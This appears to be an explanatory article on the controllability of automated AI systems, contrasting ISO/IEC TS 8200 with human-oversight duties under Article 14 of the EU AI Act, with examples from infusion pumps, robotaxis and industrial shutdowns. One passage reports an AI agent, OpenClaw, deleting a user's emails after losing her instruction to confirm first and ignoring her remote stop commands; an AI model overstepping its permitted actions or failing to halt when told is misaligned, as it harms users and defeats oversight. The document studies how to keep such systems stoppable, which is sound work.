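# Controllability of automated AI systems and rules on human oversight

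## What does controllability mean, and how does it differ from human oversight?

Controllability is the property of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lets a person or another system intervene in what it does. Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person monitors a system while it is in use and has the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Engineers build controllability into a product, while oversight also depends on staffing, training and the powers an employer gives to the person watching. Many writers nonetheless use the two terms interchangeably. Laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TS 8200, the international specification on controllability, in April 2024.

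A robotaxi incident in Arizona shows how a person can oversee a system without being able to control it. In December 2024 a driverless Waymo car taking Mike Johns, an AI consultant, to Phoenix airport circled a parking lot eight times. While it circled, a customer support agent spoke to him over the car's speakers. According to Lake's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025), she said she had no option to control the car, though she was "trying to pull it over", and asked him to use his phone app. *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo, the rider lost about five minutes and the company has since fixed the software fault.

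The agent knew what the car was doing and could talk to the passenger, but she had no command that would stop the car. Whether the car had a working stop function is a separate question from what she could do. A colleague at Waymo or the passenger's app may have had a stop command that she lacked, and neither account explains how the circling ended. A third question is how the company arranges oversight, including whom it alerts, what that person may do and whom they can call. Giving the agent a stop command would have fixed that arrangement only if the car could carry out the command.

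### The definition

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the general AI vocabulary standard. Controllability is the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". In practice, the system has to show its state to the controller and carry out the instructions it accepts from the controller. The Waymo agent could see some of the system's state but could not instruct it.

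A controller is an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. (This is different from a "controller" in data protection law, which is the body that decides why and how to process personal data.) TS 8200 deliberately leaves open who or what the controller is. A program that cuts the power when a motor overheats can be a controller. So can software that has learned its control rules by trial and reward, since TS 8200 expressly allows reinforcement learning in that role. A system can therefore meet the definition of controllability without any person involved, which is the clearest reason why controllability and human oversight are different.

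The "external" agent can also be part of the product. TS 8200 describes a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes it controllable, and counts the second as the external agent. A shutdown circuit under the bonnet of the car would be external in this sense.

The word "automated" in the title also has a precise meaning. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can change its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. Newspapers may call a robotaxi autonomous, but under this standard it is automated, because the passenger sets the destination and the car does not switch itself from carrying passengers to delivering parcels. Even an "AI agent" is defined in the standard as an automated entity that senses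 its environment and acts to achieve its goals.

A heteronomous system, the opposite of an autonomous one, is constrained by external intervention, control or oversight. *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022), a collection of terms for the European Commission's research centre, reproduces a note from the draft of 22989 which states that a controllable system is heteronomous. But a heteronomous system need not be controllable. The introduction to TS 8200 places heteronomous systems on a spectrum that starts at "no external control", which makes sense only if oversight without control is enough to make a system heteronomous.

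Other fields define autonomy differently. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in RAPS's medical-device handbook, defines a device as autonomous if it gives the user no means to intervene in time. By that test, the circling robotaxi was autonomous with respect to the support agent, but by the test in 22989 it was not. Anyone comparing two documents on "autonomous systems" has to check which test each one uses.

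### "A technical prerequisite"

According to clause 5.1 of TS 8200, "Controllability is a technical prerequisite of human oversight of an AI system" because it makes the interface between human and machine technically feasible. If nothing a person does can change the system's state, a person assigned to oversee it can only watch.

Controllability is necessary for human oversight but not sufficient. A car with a flawless stop function has no human oversight if nobody is on shift, or if the person on shift does not understand the screen. A product must be controllable before anyone can oversee it in use, but this does not settle the order in which engineers and lawmakers should work, and a legislature can require both in the same act.

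Human oversight does not always require a controllable system. If software only ranks job applicants, a recruiter can discard the ranking without giving the software any instruction. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on how people take part in automated decisions, counts both the AI system and the resulting decision among the things an overseer can intervene on. Controllability matters most for oversight when a system's outputs take effect on their own, as when a car moves or a program deletes files.

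The "prerequisite" sentence also creates no duty by itself. Standards are voluntary, unlike laws, which bind everyone within their scope and can be enforced by authorities or courts. Companies follow standards because customers expect it, or because a contract or a law refers to them. The foreword to the British edition of 22989, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". The "prerequisite" sentence comes from a technical specification, which has less standing than an International Standard such as 22989, where controllability is defined. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when they have not yet sought, or not yet reached, the full agreement that an International Standard needs. The sentence is still good evidence of what a committee of experts thought in 2024.

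### Other meanings of "control"

The standards on AI use "control" in several senses, and the drafters of TS 8200 went through them to mark which ones they share.

| Document | Subject | What "control" means there | Same sense as TS 8200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Trustworthiness | An operator can take over from the AI system | Yes, though TR 24028 has no definition |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality | "User controllability", a part of usability: an interface through which a controller can act | Partly; TS 8200 concerns the functions behind the interface |
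| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Control of equipment, including control by automated equipment | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Control of risk, by repeatedly assessing and reducing it | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | An organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk | No |

The last row causes the most trouble in practice. A company can truthfully report that it has "controls" for its AI, meaning a policy and a committee that approves new projects, and still have no way to halt a running system. The usability row causes a smaller problem. A stop function that only a developer can reach, through server commands, may satisfy TS 8200 but be useless to the nurse or driver who needs it.

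Car makers use yet another definition of controllability. In ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, it means the ability to avoid harm through the driver's timely reactions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes widening this definition because some cars no longer have a driver.

Researchers tend to use the term broadly. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires effective controllability, lists five properties that a controllable system must have, including a clear ranking of whose instructions prevail, timely interruption, and records that let others verify an intervention afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "human controllability" much more broadly, to include operators' awareness of the situation, their authority to decide, and even regulatory oversight.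 This definition covers the product, the person and the institution at once, so it cannot help anyone find out which of them failed when a car drives in circles.

By contrast, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes controllability, which can mean directing an interaction throughout, from "intervenability", which means stepping in occasionally so that users need not monitor the AI in detail. TS 8200's definition of controllability is close to this sense of intervenability, since it requires only that a controller can intervene.

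### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by when each happens and at what level. Control is operational and happens before or while a system runs. Examples are a programmed limit, a sandbox that confines the software, and a person who can shut it down. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, as with accident reports or an appeal to a human reviewer. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is meant to detect and repair them, or to give firms a reason to avoid future ones. The distinction draws on research on company boards, where directors oversee managers without doing the managers' work.

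Control and oversight can each exist without the other. A fuel injection pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance and a program enforces them. This is control without human oversight while the engine runs. A right to appeal against an automated refusal of credit is oversight, and it can work without any means of halting the software. If oversight includes such rights, the sentence in TS 8200 that calls control a "prerequisite" for it would be false. Manheim and Homewood avoid this problem with a narrower claim, that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control. For example, an anomaly detector that alerts a human prevents harm only if the human can then act on the anomaly.

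Their distinction between control and oversight is not always clear. They class real-time monitoring and intervention by a person as "active oversight", although its timing and effect make it a form of control. They also accept that the classification depends on where management draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with a human quality inspector at the end can be treated as an automated system under outside oversight or as a single system that includes the inspector, whose job is the same either way. The human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires largely corresponds to active oversight, the kind that needs a controllable system.

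### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux address an ambiguity in the term "human in the loop". Computer scientists use it both for a worker who labels training examples on request and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux propose to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect without the person's contribution, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision takes effect anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. A well-known scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" directly below "the human has a limited time to veto", as though the second were only slightly more automated. In Baum and Laux's view, the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

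Baum and Laux describe human oversight as an on-the-loop role in which the overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so that risks are substantially reduced. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case, and always does, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. Baum and Laux conclude that the AI Act's demand for effective oversight may protect people better than the rule on automated decisions in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, where the only test is whether a decision was based solely on automated processing.

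Reserving the word "oversight" for the person who can interrupt a system is partly a choice of vocabulary, since many people would also call a careful approver an overseer. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but warn that running a process makes it harder to judge from outside. The distinction matters more than the label because an approver needs a system that waits for approval, while an overseer needs one that can be interrupted while it runs. The medical-device chapter from RAPS makes nearly the same distinction between "direct control" and "supervisory control", and adds "no control" for devices that allow neither.

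The controls a person needs depend on when they intervene. They can watch the system live and step in at once, read its logs every week and correct its future behaviour, or set limits before it starts. Emergency braking in a car happens too quickly for live correction, but someone can adjust its sensitivity in advance. All three approaches require some way to change the system's behaviour, but only live intervention requires a stop that works within seconds.

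A case from February 2026 shows how easily a person can overestimate their control over an AI system. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, a program that carries out office tasks by itself, to her email and told it to confirm before acting. As Ahmed reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. On her full inbox, the program started deleting emails. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue explained that the program had lost her instruction during "context compaction", the shortening of earlier conversation to save space. She sent commands to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer hosting the program to end it there.

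Yue wanted the system to wait for her approval, but she had only asked for this in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. By Baum and Laux's test, she had therefore been on the loop from the start. She could stop the system only from the machine itself.

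## How does a person take control of a running AI system?

Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can show a controller its states well enough for the controller to control it, and if it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state. Summer Yue could see OpenClaw's state from her phone, but she needed the computer hosting it to make it carry out her instructions.

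The specification takes its definition of the verb "control" from engineering, where it means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. A controller therefore needs to know the expected output as well as the actual one. For example, a hospital pump may use AI software to adjust the flow of a drug into a patient's vein. A nurse who reads "12 ml per hour" on the screen but does not know what the doctor ordered cannot tell whether to correct the pump.

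### Dividing operation into states

The pump's flow, tube pressure and battery charge can each take any value between zero and a maximum, so nobody can write a rule for every combination. In TS 8200, a state is one of several stages or phases of operation, and a set of states in effect maps a continuous space of parameters to a short list. The pump's designers might assign every combination of flow, pressure and charge to "infusing within limits", "infusing above the limit", "blocked", "on hold" or "off".

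The drafters recommend four properties for each state. It should be meaningful for the system's purpose, like "on hold" rather than "processor at 61%". It should last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. Qualified people should be able to observe it by technical means, such as logs, debugging tools, or breakpoints that pause a program at a chosen line. A defined set of operations should lead into it, so that a tester or controller can deliberately put the system in that state.

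People with debugging tools are usually engineers, so a pump could meet the recommendation on observation while showing the nurse nothing. The condition about representing states is stricter because it requires the controller to see enough to control the system. Dividing operation into states also discards information. If the limit is 10 ml per hour, rates of 11 and 200 both count as "infusing above the limit", although the patient has far less time at 200. Designers can add a separate state for gross overdoses, but this creates more transitions to test.

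A safe state is defined as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", and every other state is unsafe. Whether the system works as specified is a separate matter. TS 8200 gives the example of an AI system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted a repayment risk. The system has failed, but it is not necessarily in an unsafe state. A system can also be in an unsafe state while working as specified, for example when a doctor types 50 instead of 5 and a pump delivers exactly 50.

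The loan example fits the definition poorly. A wrongly refused loan is an unwanted consequence for the applicant, but the definition leaves open whose wishes count. Before sorting states into safe and unsafe, a developer has to write down which consequences matter and for whom.

The specification counts uncertain states as unsafe. It gives no reason, but one follows from the definition. To call a state safe, someone must be able to rule out harm and loss of control, now and later, and nobody can do that for a state they cannot identify. If the pump's flow sensor breaks, the pump is in an unsafe state even if the flow is correct.

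The rule has wide effects for AI because developers cannot determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance. TS 8200 acknowledges that unidentified states can therefore always exist. Designers cannot test a state they have not thought of, but they can decide beforehand what the system should do when its state matches none of those they have identified. Railways had such a rule in the nineteenth century. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on interrupting machines, describes how railway staff in London warned drivers of a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop. If no further signal followed, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the driver to treat the silence as a danger signal.

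In an out of control state, a system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. TS 8200 lists communication interruption, "system defection" (presumably a defect), resource limitation and security among the causes. On the pump, these might be a dropped network connection, a jammed motor, a processor too overloaded to read the keypad, and an intruder who has changed the password. All of these can happen without software that resists being stopped. Yue could still end OpenClaw from one place, so it was probably not out of control under this definition, which concerns the system as a whole.

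### Moving from one state to another

A system can change state because a controller instructs it to, because a defined condition holds and the system responds by itself, or because an outside event forces the change, as when a power cut stops a machine. TS 8200 distinguishes conditions that are sufficient to cause a transition from those that are only necessary. Pressing "hold" on a pump is sufficient if it always stops the pump, but only necessary if the pump also requires a staff code. The code prevents confused patients and curious children from stopping the pump, but it also prevents a visitor without the code from stopping it in an emergency, so the designers have to weigh unwanted stops against missed ones.

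During development, the makers of a system should identify its target states, a finite set of states that stakeholders find acceptable, and test whether the system can reach them. For a human to control the system, these states must also be stable, meaning that their parameters stay within a set tolerance for a set time. If a pump switched between "hold" and "infusing" several times a second, for example, neither state would last long enough for a nurse to act on it.

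The change has up to two parts, launching and adaptation. During launching, the system carries out internal operations such as calling functions and allocating memory. During adaptation, it adjusts to how its surroundings react. In the specification's example, a car speeds up, which changes its air resistance and stability, and its electronics keep adjusting until it has settled at the higher speed. The pump's motor might stop at once while pressure stored in the tube pushes out a little more of the drug, so a controller who sees "stopping" on a screen should not assume that the system has stopped.

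If a transition fails, the system can return to its original state, for instance through a reset, and then try again or stay there. This works for a pump that fails to start, but not when the original state is the dangerous one, as when a pump delivering too much of a drug fails to respond to "hold". For such transitions, designers need another fallback, such as a mechanical clamp on the tube.

Successful transitions can also have irreversible side effects. TS 8200 advises careful attention to these in manufacturing and material processing. For example, an operator can cool an overheated furnace but can't recover the batch of steel that was spoiled inside it.

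### Control points and handovers

A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. It can be a software function, a physical part such as a switch, or a subsystem that receives signals. The span of control is the set of control points that someone can use for a given purpose. (In management, the same phrase means the number of people who report to one manager.) For stopping the drug, the pump's span of control might consist of the "hold" key, a clamp on the tube and a remote command from the nurses' station. For lowering the dose, the span would include the rate keys but not the clamp. If a battery takes over when someone turns the mains off, the mains switch might belong to neither span.

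Under TS 8200, control is effective only if the controller acts at a time when control is possible with acceptable side effects, uses the correct span of control, and gets the intended result. Developers can build features specifically for control or rely on ordinary functions that can also be used for it, such as a computer's usual command for closing a program.

A controller can observe the system by requesting values from it, by receiving signals that it sends, or by watching what it physically does. For example, a nurse can open an infusion pump's status page, hear its alarm, or count the drops falling in the drip chamber. The status page helps only when someone looks at it, while the alarm sounds without a request. Both depend on the pump measuring its own flow correctly. Counting drops is slower but does not depend on the pump's measurements.

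The full specification costs 159 Swiss francs from ISO/IEC, and the free extract ends partway through clause 6.1, on control in general. The public can read only the headings of the later clauses, including those on transfer, cost and collaborative control, together with the definitions of some terms.

According to those definitions, a controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the points and another takes them over. The transfer itself does not apply any control. When one nurse takes over the pump from another at the end of a shift, the drug keeps flowing at the same rate until the new nurse changes it.

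BSI's *Information technology -- Artificial intelligence -- Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a notice inviting comments on the original proposal, described a transfer of control "between an AI system and a human or another external agent". In the published definition, control instead passes from one controller to another, and clause 5.1 adds that an AI system does not control itself. Under this definition, a nurse can take over the pump from a colleague or from a program that supervises the dosing software, but not from the dosing software itself. The introduction still partly reflects the older account, since it mentions uncertainty on the AI system's side of a transfer.

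A handover can leave a gap if one controller gives up control before the other has taken it. It can also create an overlap, in which both hold the same control points and give conflicting commands. Engagement can include a confirmation, which prevents a gap if the outgoing controller waits for it. TS 8200 also defines an "atomic operation", which either happens completely or not at all. An atomic handover could not stop halfway, but the definitions do not require handovers to be atomic.

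The drafters expected uncertainty on both sides of a transfer and recommended careful design to remove, minimise or mitigate it. The pump might change state while the new nurse is still reading the screen, and the nurse might not know whether the pump has accepted a command. An incident on the London Underground shows what people may do when they get no confirmation. Perez describes how a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station in 2013 and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had gone through. A similar evacuation took place at Clapham Common station ten years later.

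Using a control also consumes resources, such as time, energy and material, and can affect the surroundings, according to TS 8200. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Fear of such disruption can lead an operator to hide a control point. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because officials worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

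Transferring control itself takes time and effort. For example, a nurse may have to leave another patient and read the screen before doing anything to the pump. One aim in BSI's original proposal was that a transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with as little interruption as possible to both sides. The published introduction presents similar limits only as an ideal.

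The specification has a clause on collaborative control but does not define the term. It ordinarily means that several controllers share a system, and they need a rule about who may do what. California adopted such a rule for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to Perez, under it any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Similarly, a hospital could let anyone press "hold" on a pump but allow only a nurse to restart it.

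### Is there enough time?

A person can prevent harm only if the whole chain of steps from fault to safe state is shorter than the time the fault takes to cause harm:

time to detect + time to alert + time to understand + time to command + time to reach a safe state < time to harm

Suppose the AI software on the pump raises the flow far above the ordered dose, and this harms the patient after 20 seconds. The pump's monitor takes 4 seconds to detect the fault and 2 to sound an alarm. A nurse takes 15 seconds to reach the screen and understand the problem, and 1 to press "hold". The pump then takes 3 seconds to reach a safe state. The total is 25 seconds, so the patient is harmed 5 seconds before the pump is safe. Human oversight has failed even though the pump displays its state and its stop button works.

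| Design of the pump | Fault to safe state | Time to harm | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 + 2 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 25 s | 20 s | −5 s |
| Instant detection and alarm | 0 + 0 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 19 s | 20 s | 1 s |
| Warning 10 s before the flow rises | 25 − 10 = 15 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Cap that halves the excess flow | 25 s | 40 s | 15 s |
| Automatic hold | 4 + 3 = 7 s | 20 s | 13 s |

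A faster alarm barely helps. Even if the monitor detected the fault and sounded the alarm instantly, the nurse would have only one second to spare, and any small delay on the way to the bed would use it up. A warning before the fault takes effect helps more. If the software had to display every large increase 10 seconds before making it, the nurse could start 10 seconds earlier and the pump would be safe 15 seconds after the flow rose. This works only for changes that the software plans, so it would not warn the nurse of a broken motor.

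Slowing the pump extends the time to harm without changing the nurse's work. If harm depends on the total excess of the drug, a cap that halves the excess flow doubles that time to 40 seconds. But the cap would also slow the pump when a patient urgently needed more of the drug, and the monitor might take longer to detect a smaller deviation.

With an automatic hold, a program stops the flow as soon as the monitor detects a fault. If its command takes no noticeable time, the pump is safe after 7 seconds. The program is the controller during the emergency, and the nurse decides afterwards whether to restart the flow. False alarms therefore need a second time budget. The nurse would press "restart" after 22 seconds. If restarting takes 3 seconds, the flow would resume after 25 seconds, leaving the patient without the drug for 18 seconds. If that is too long, the pump needs a different safe state,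 such as a low fixed flow.

The 15 seconds allowed for understanding the problem are the least certain figure in the example, because a person may never find the right explanation. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms in the control room showed high pressure in the equipment. Perez recounts that the staff attributed this to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

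People may also see the danger and still not give the command. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The escalator had a stop button both times, but two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference.

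### Why stopping is not always safe

The time budget assumes that the patient is safe once the pump is on hold. On many machines, safety depends on how they are stopped. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then cuts power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest in a controlled way but leaves the power on. *Stop Categories*, from the documentation of the robot arm maker Universal Robots, adds that the company's robots keep to their planned trajectory during a category 2 stop.

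Cutting the power to a machine may leave it unable to brake, so that it coasts to a stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the company's product documentation, warns people not to enter the zone of operation while a machine coasts down, because they could be killed or seriously injured. A controlled stop avoids the coasting but depends on the controls still working.

Industry sources do not fully agree on which stop category suits an emergency. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, allows categories 0 and 1 in the event of danger and reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article on the similar American standard NFPA 79, assigns emergency stops to category 1. The better choice depends on whether the machine is more dangerous coasting or running under power for a moment longer.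 The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has separate headings for normal, operational and emergency stops, and another for failures of the power supply or network connection.

Software can stop in comparable ways. Ending a program at once resembles category 0, and letting it finish its current operation before it exits resembles category 1. Pausing it while it stays logged in to its accounts resembles category 2. A paused program is easy to restart, but it keeps all its access.

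Even an escalator needs more than one kind of stop. Perez describes a "glide stop" for ordinary use, which slows the steps gradually to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders do not fall forward. The emergency button stops the steps immediately, which can injure people.

In a chemical plant, the order of the shutdown steps matters as well as their speed. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, and cutting the power or closing a valve without accounting for this may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown in advance and provide several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms. If a measurement crosses a threshold, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if the other layers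 fail. In a common design, the plant also moves towards its safe state when the automatic system loses power or signal, because engineers treat an uncertain state as unsafe.

American law reflects the same concern. Federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", and even a court that halts work at a dangerous workplace must let the operation end "in a safe and orderly manner". Perez concludes that the legal question is now both whether someone may stop a system and "what kind of stop it can survive".

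Attackers can also target the automatic shutdown system itself. When a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly in 2017, the cause turned out to be a piece of malware now known as Triton. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and had not meant to cause the shutdown that exposed it. In TS 8200's terms, the attackers had targeted the system that makes the plant controllable.

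A system can also be unsafe after it has stopped completely, if its state can lead to harm later. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night, as Perez recounts, a fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with emergency orders on securing stopped trains.

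## Which legal duties of human oversight depend on a controllable system?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns some engineering requirements for controllable systems into legal duties. It divides these duties between the provider, which places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and the deployer, which uses it. If a company sells a hospital an infusion pump run by AI software, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

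The Act's duties on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as the courts or access to education (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A program that tidies its owner's inbox, as OpenClaw did for Summer Yue, would normally fall under neither annex, so these rules would not require its maker to provide a working way to stop it.

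*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the duties back to a 2020 European Commission White Paper, which gave four examples of oversight. A person could approve each output before it took effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system at work and correct or disable it. Designers could also build in limits at which the system would hand the decision to a human. The Act lists abilities that the overseer must have, rather than choosing between these models.

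### The five abilities in Article 14

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (official online text, as amended in July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The article does not use the word "controllability", and only point (e) of that list requires controllability in every case.

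| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What the system must offer | Does this need a controllable system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect anomalies | A readable state, for example through a status display, alarms and logs | Half of it: the system must show its state but need not take instructions |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Reminders or a display of uncertainty can help, but most of this depends on the person | No |
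| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Output with a clear meaning, and tools for interpreting it | No |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Output that waits for a person or that someone can undo | Only if the output takes effect by itself |
| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or stop it | Control points that work during use, and a safe state that the system can reach | Yes |

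The abilities listed in point (d) place different demands on a system. Suppose a university uses AI software to score applicants. An admissions officer can disregard a low score without touching the software. To override the score, the officer needs a field for entering a different result, and the software has to use that result from then on. Reversal is harder still. If the software has already emailed a rejection, the officer can send a second email, but the applicant may have accepted a place elsewhere. Perez proposes that for some actions the law should require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, for instance by keeping deleted files recoverable. Article 14 contains no such rule, so each provider must work out which outputs need a delay.

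Under point (e), the overseer must be able to use a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one. The definition in TS 8200 could fill this gap in practice, but it is not binding. Article 14 also sets no time limit for the stop to take effect. A provider can derive one from the word "effectively", since the system must stop before the harm occurs to prevent it.

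The phrase also requires both a halt and a safe state, which can conflict. For a patient who depends on a drug, the safest state of a pump may be a low fixed flow, which is not a halt. The conflict disappears if "the system" means the AI software, which can halt while simpler electronics keep the drug flowing. This reading is more sensible because the Act regulates AI systems, and applying the phrase to the whole pump would force the maker to build a stop that endangers the patient.

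Under recital 73 in the Act's preamble, a system should also have built-in constraints that it cannot override. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw to confirm before acting would not have qualified as such a constraint. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

The overseer must have each of the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might argue that software which only scores applicants needs no stop button, because the officer can ignore the scores. That seems right if a person makes every decision, but the same argument would be hard to defend for a pump. The White Paper also called for oversight proportionate to risk, but Griesel and Matschak note that its rules covered only high-risk systems, which left limited room for weak measures.

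### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14(3) divides oversight measures into two types. The provider builds some into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The pump's maker would build the "hold" key, and might leave the hospital to keep a nurse close enough to reach it in time. The Act allows "either one or both" types, so its wording would let a provider leave every measure to the deployer. In practice, point (e) prevents this for a machine such as the pump, because extra staff cannot make up for a missing stop function.

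Article 14(5) sets an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are in the loop. The rule therefore does not require a means of interrupting the system, but the system must not act on a match by itself, for example by locking a gate. If lawmakers consider the two-person requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

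The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The support agent in the Waymo case may have had the training, but she had no command that let her apply it. In the Act's terms, that could be the provider's failure if no such command existed, or the deployer's if the company had one and did not give it to her.

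If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Suspending use is different from stopping a running system. A hospital with enough spare pumps can suspend its use of a pump without a stop button, by moving patients one by one to another model. The duty also depends on the deployer's own judgement that there is a risk, which Perez calls a "self-judging trigger".

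Providers must also document human oversight. Under Article 13(3)(d), the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to assess which oversight measures are needed. As Perez points out, interpretation aids are the only technical measures that either provision names. A provider must still describe the stop function as one of the oversight measures, but nothing prescribes details such as how long the stop takes or which state it leads to. National authorities can restrict, prohibit or recall a system that lacks the required documentation.

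No public authority has the power to press the stop button. When a national market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling the system, but this procedure is for defective products rather than emergencies. Perez describes the overseer, deployer, provider and authority as linked by a chain of notifications in which nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped running.

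The provider's duties can also move to another company. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, becomes its provider, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model on its own servers. The new provider must then supply a way to stop the system, which it may not be able to do. Lawmakers eased this problem in 2026 by specifying what the original provider must hand over. The list includes known failure modes and technical access for testing, but it does not mention any means of halting the model.

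General-purpose models, which can underlie many different systems, have separate rules. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. A voluntary code of practice for these providers treats "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as a systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

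### When the European duties apply

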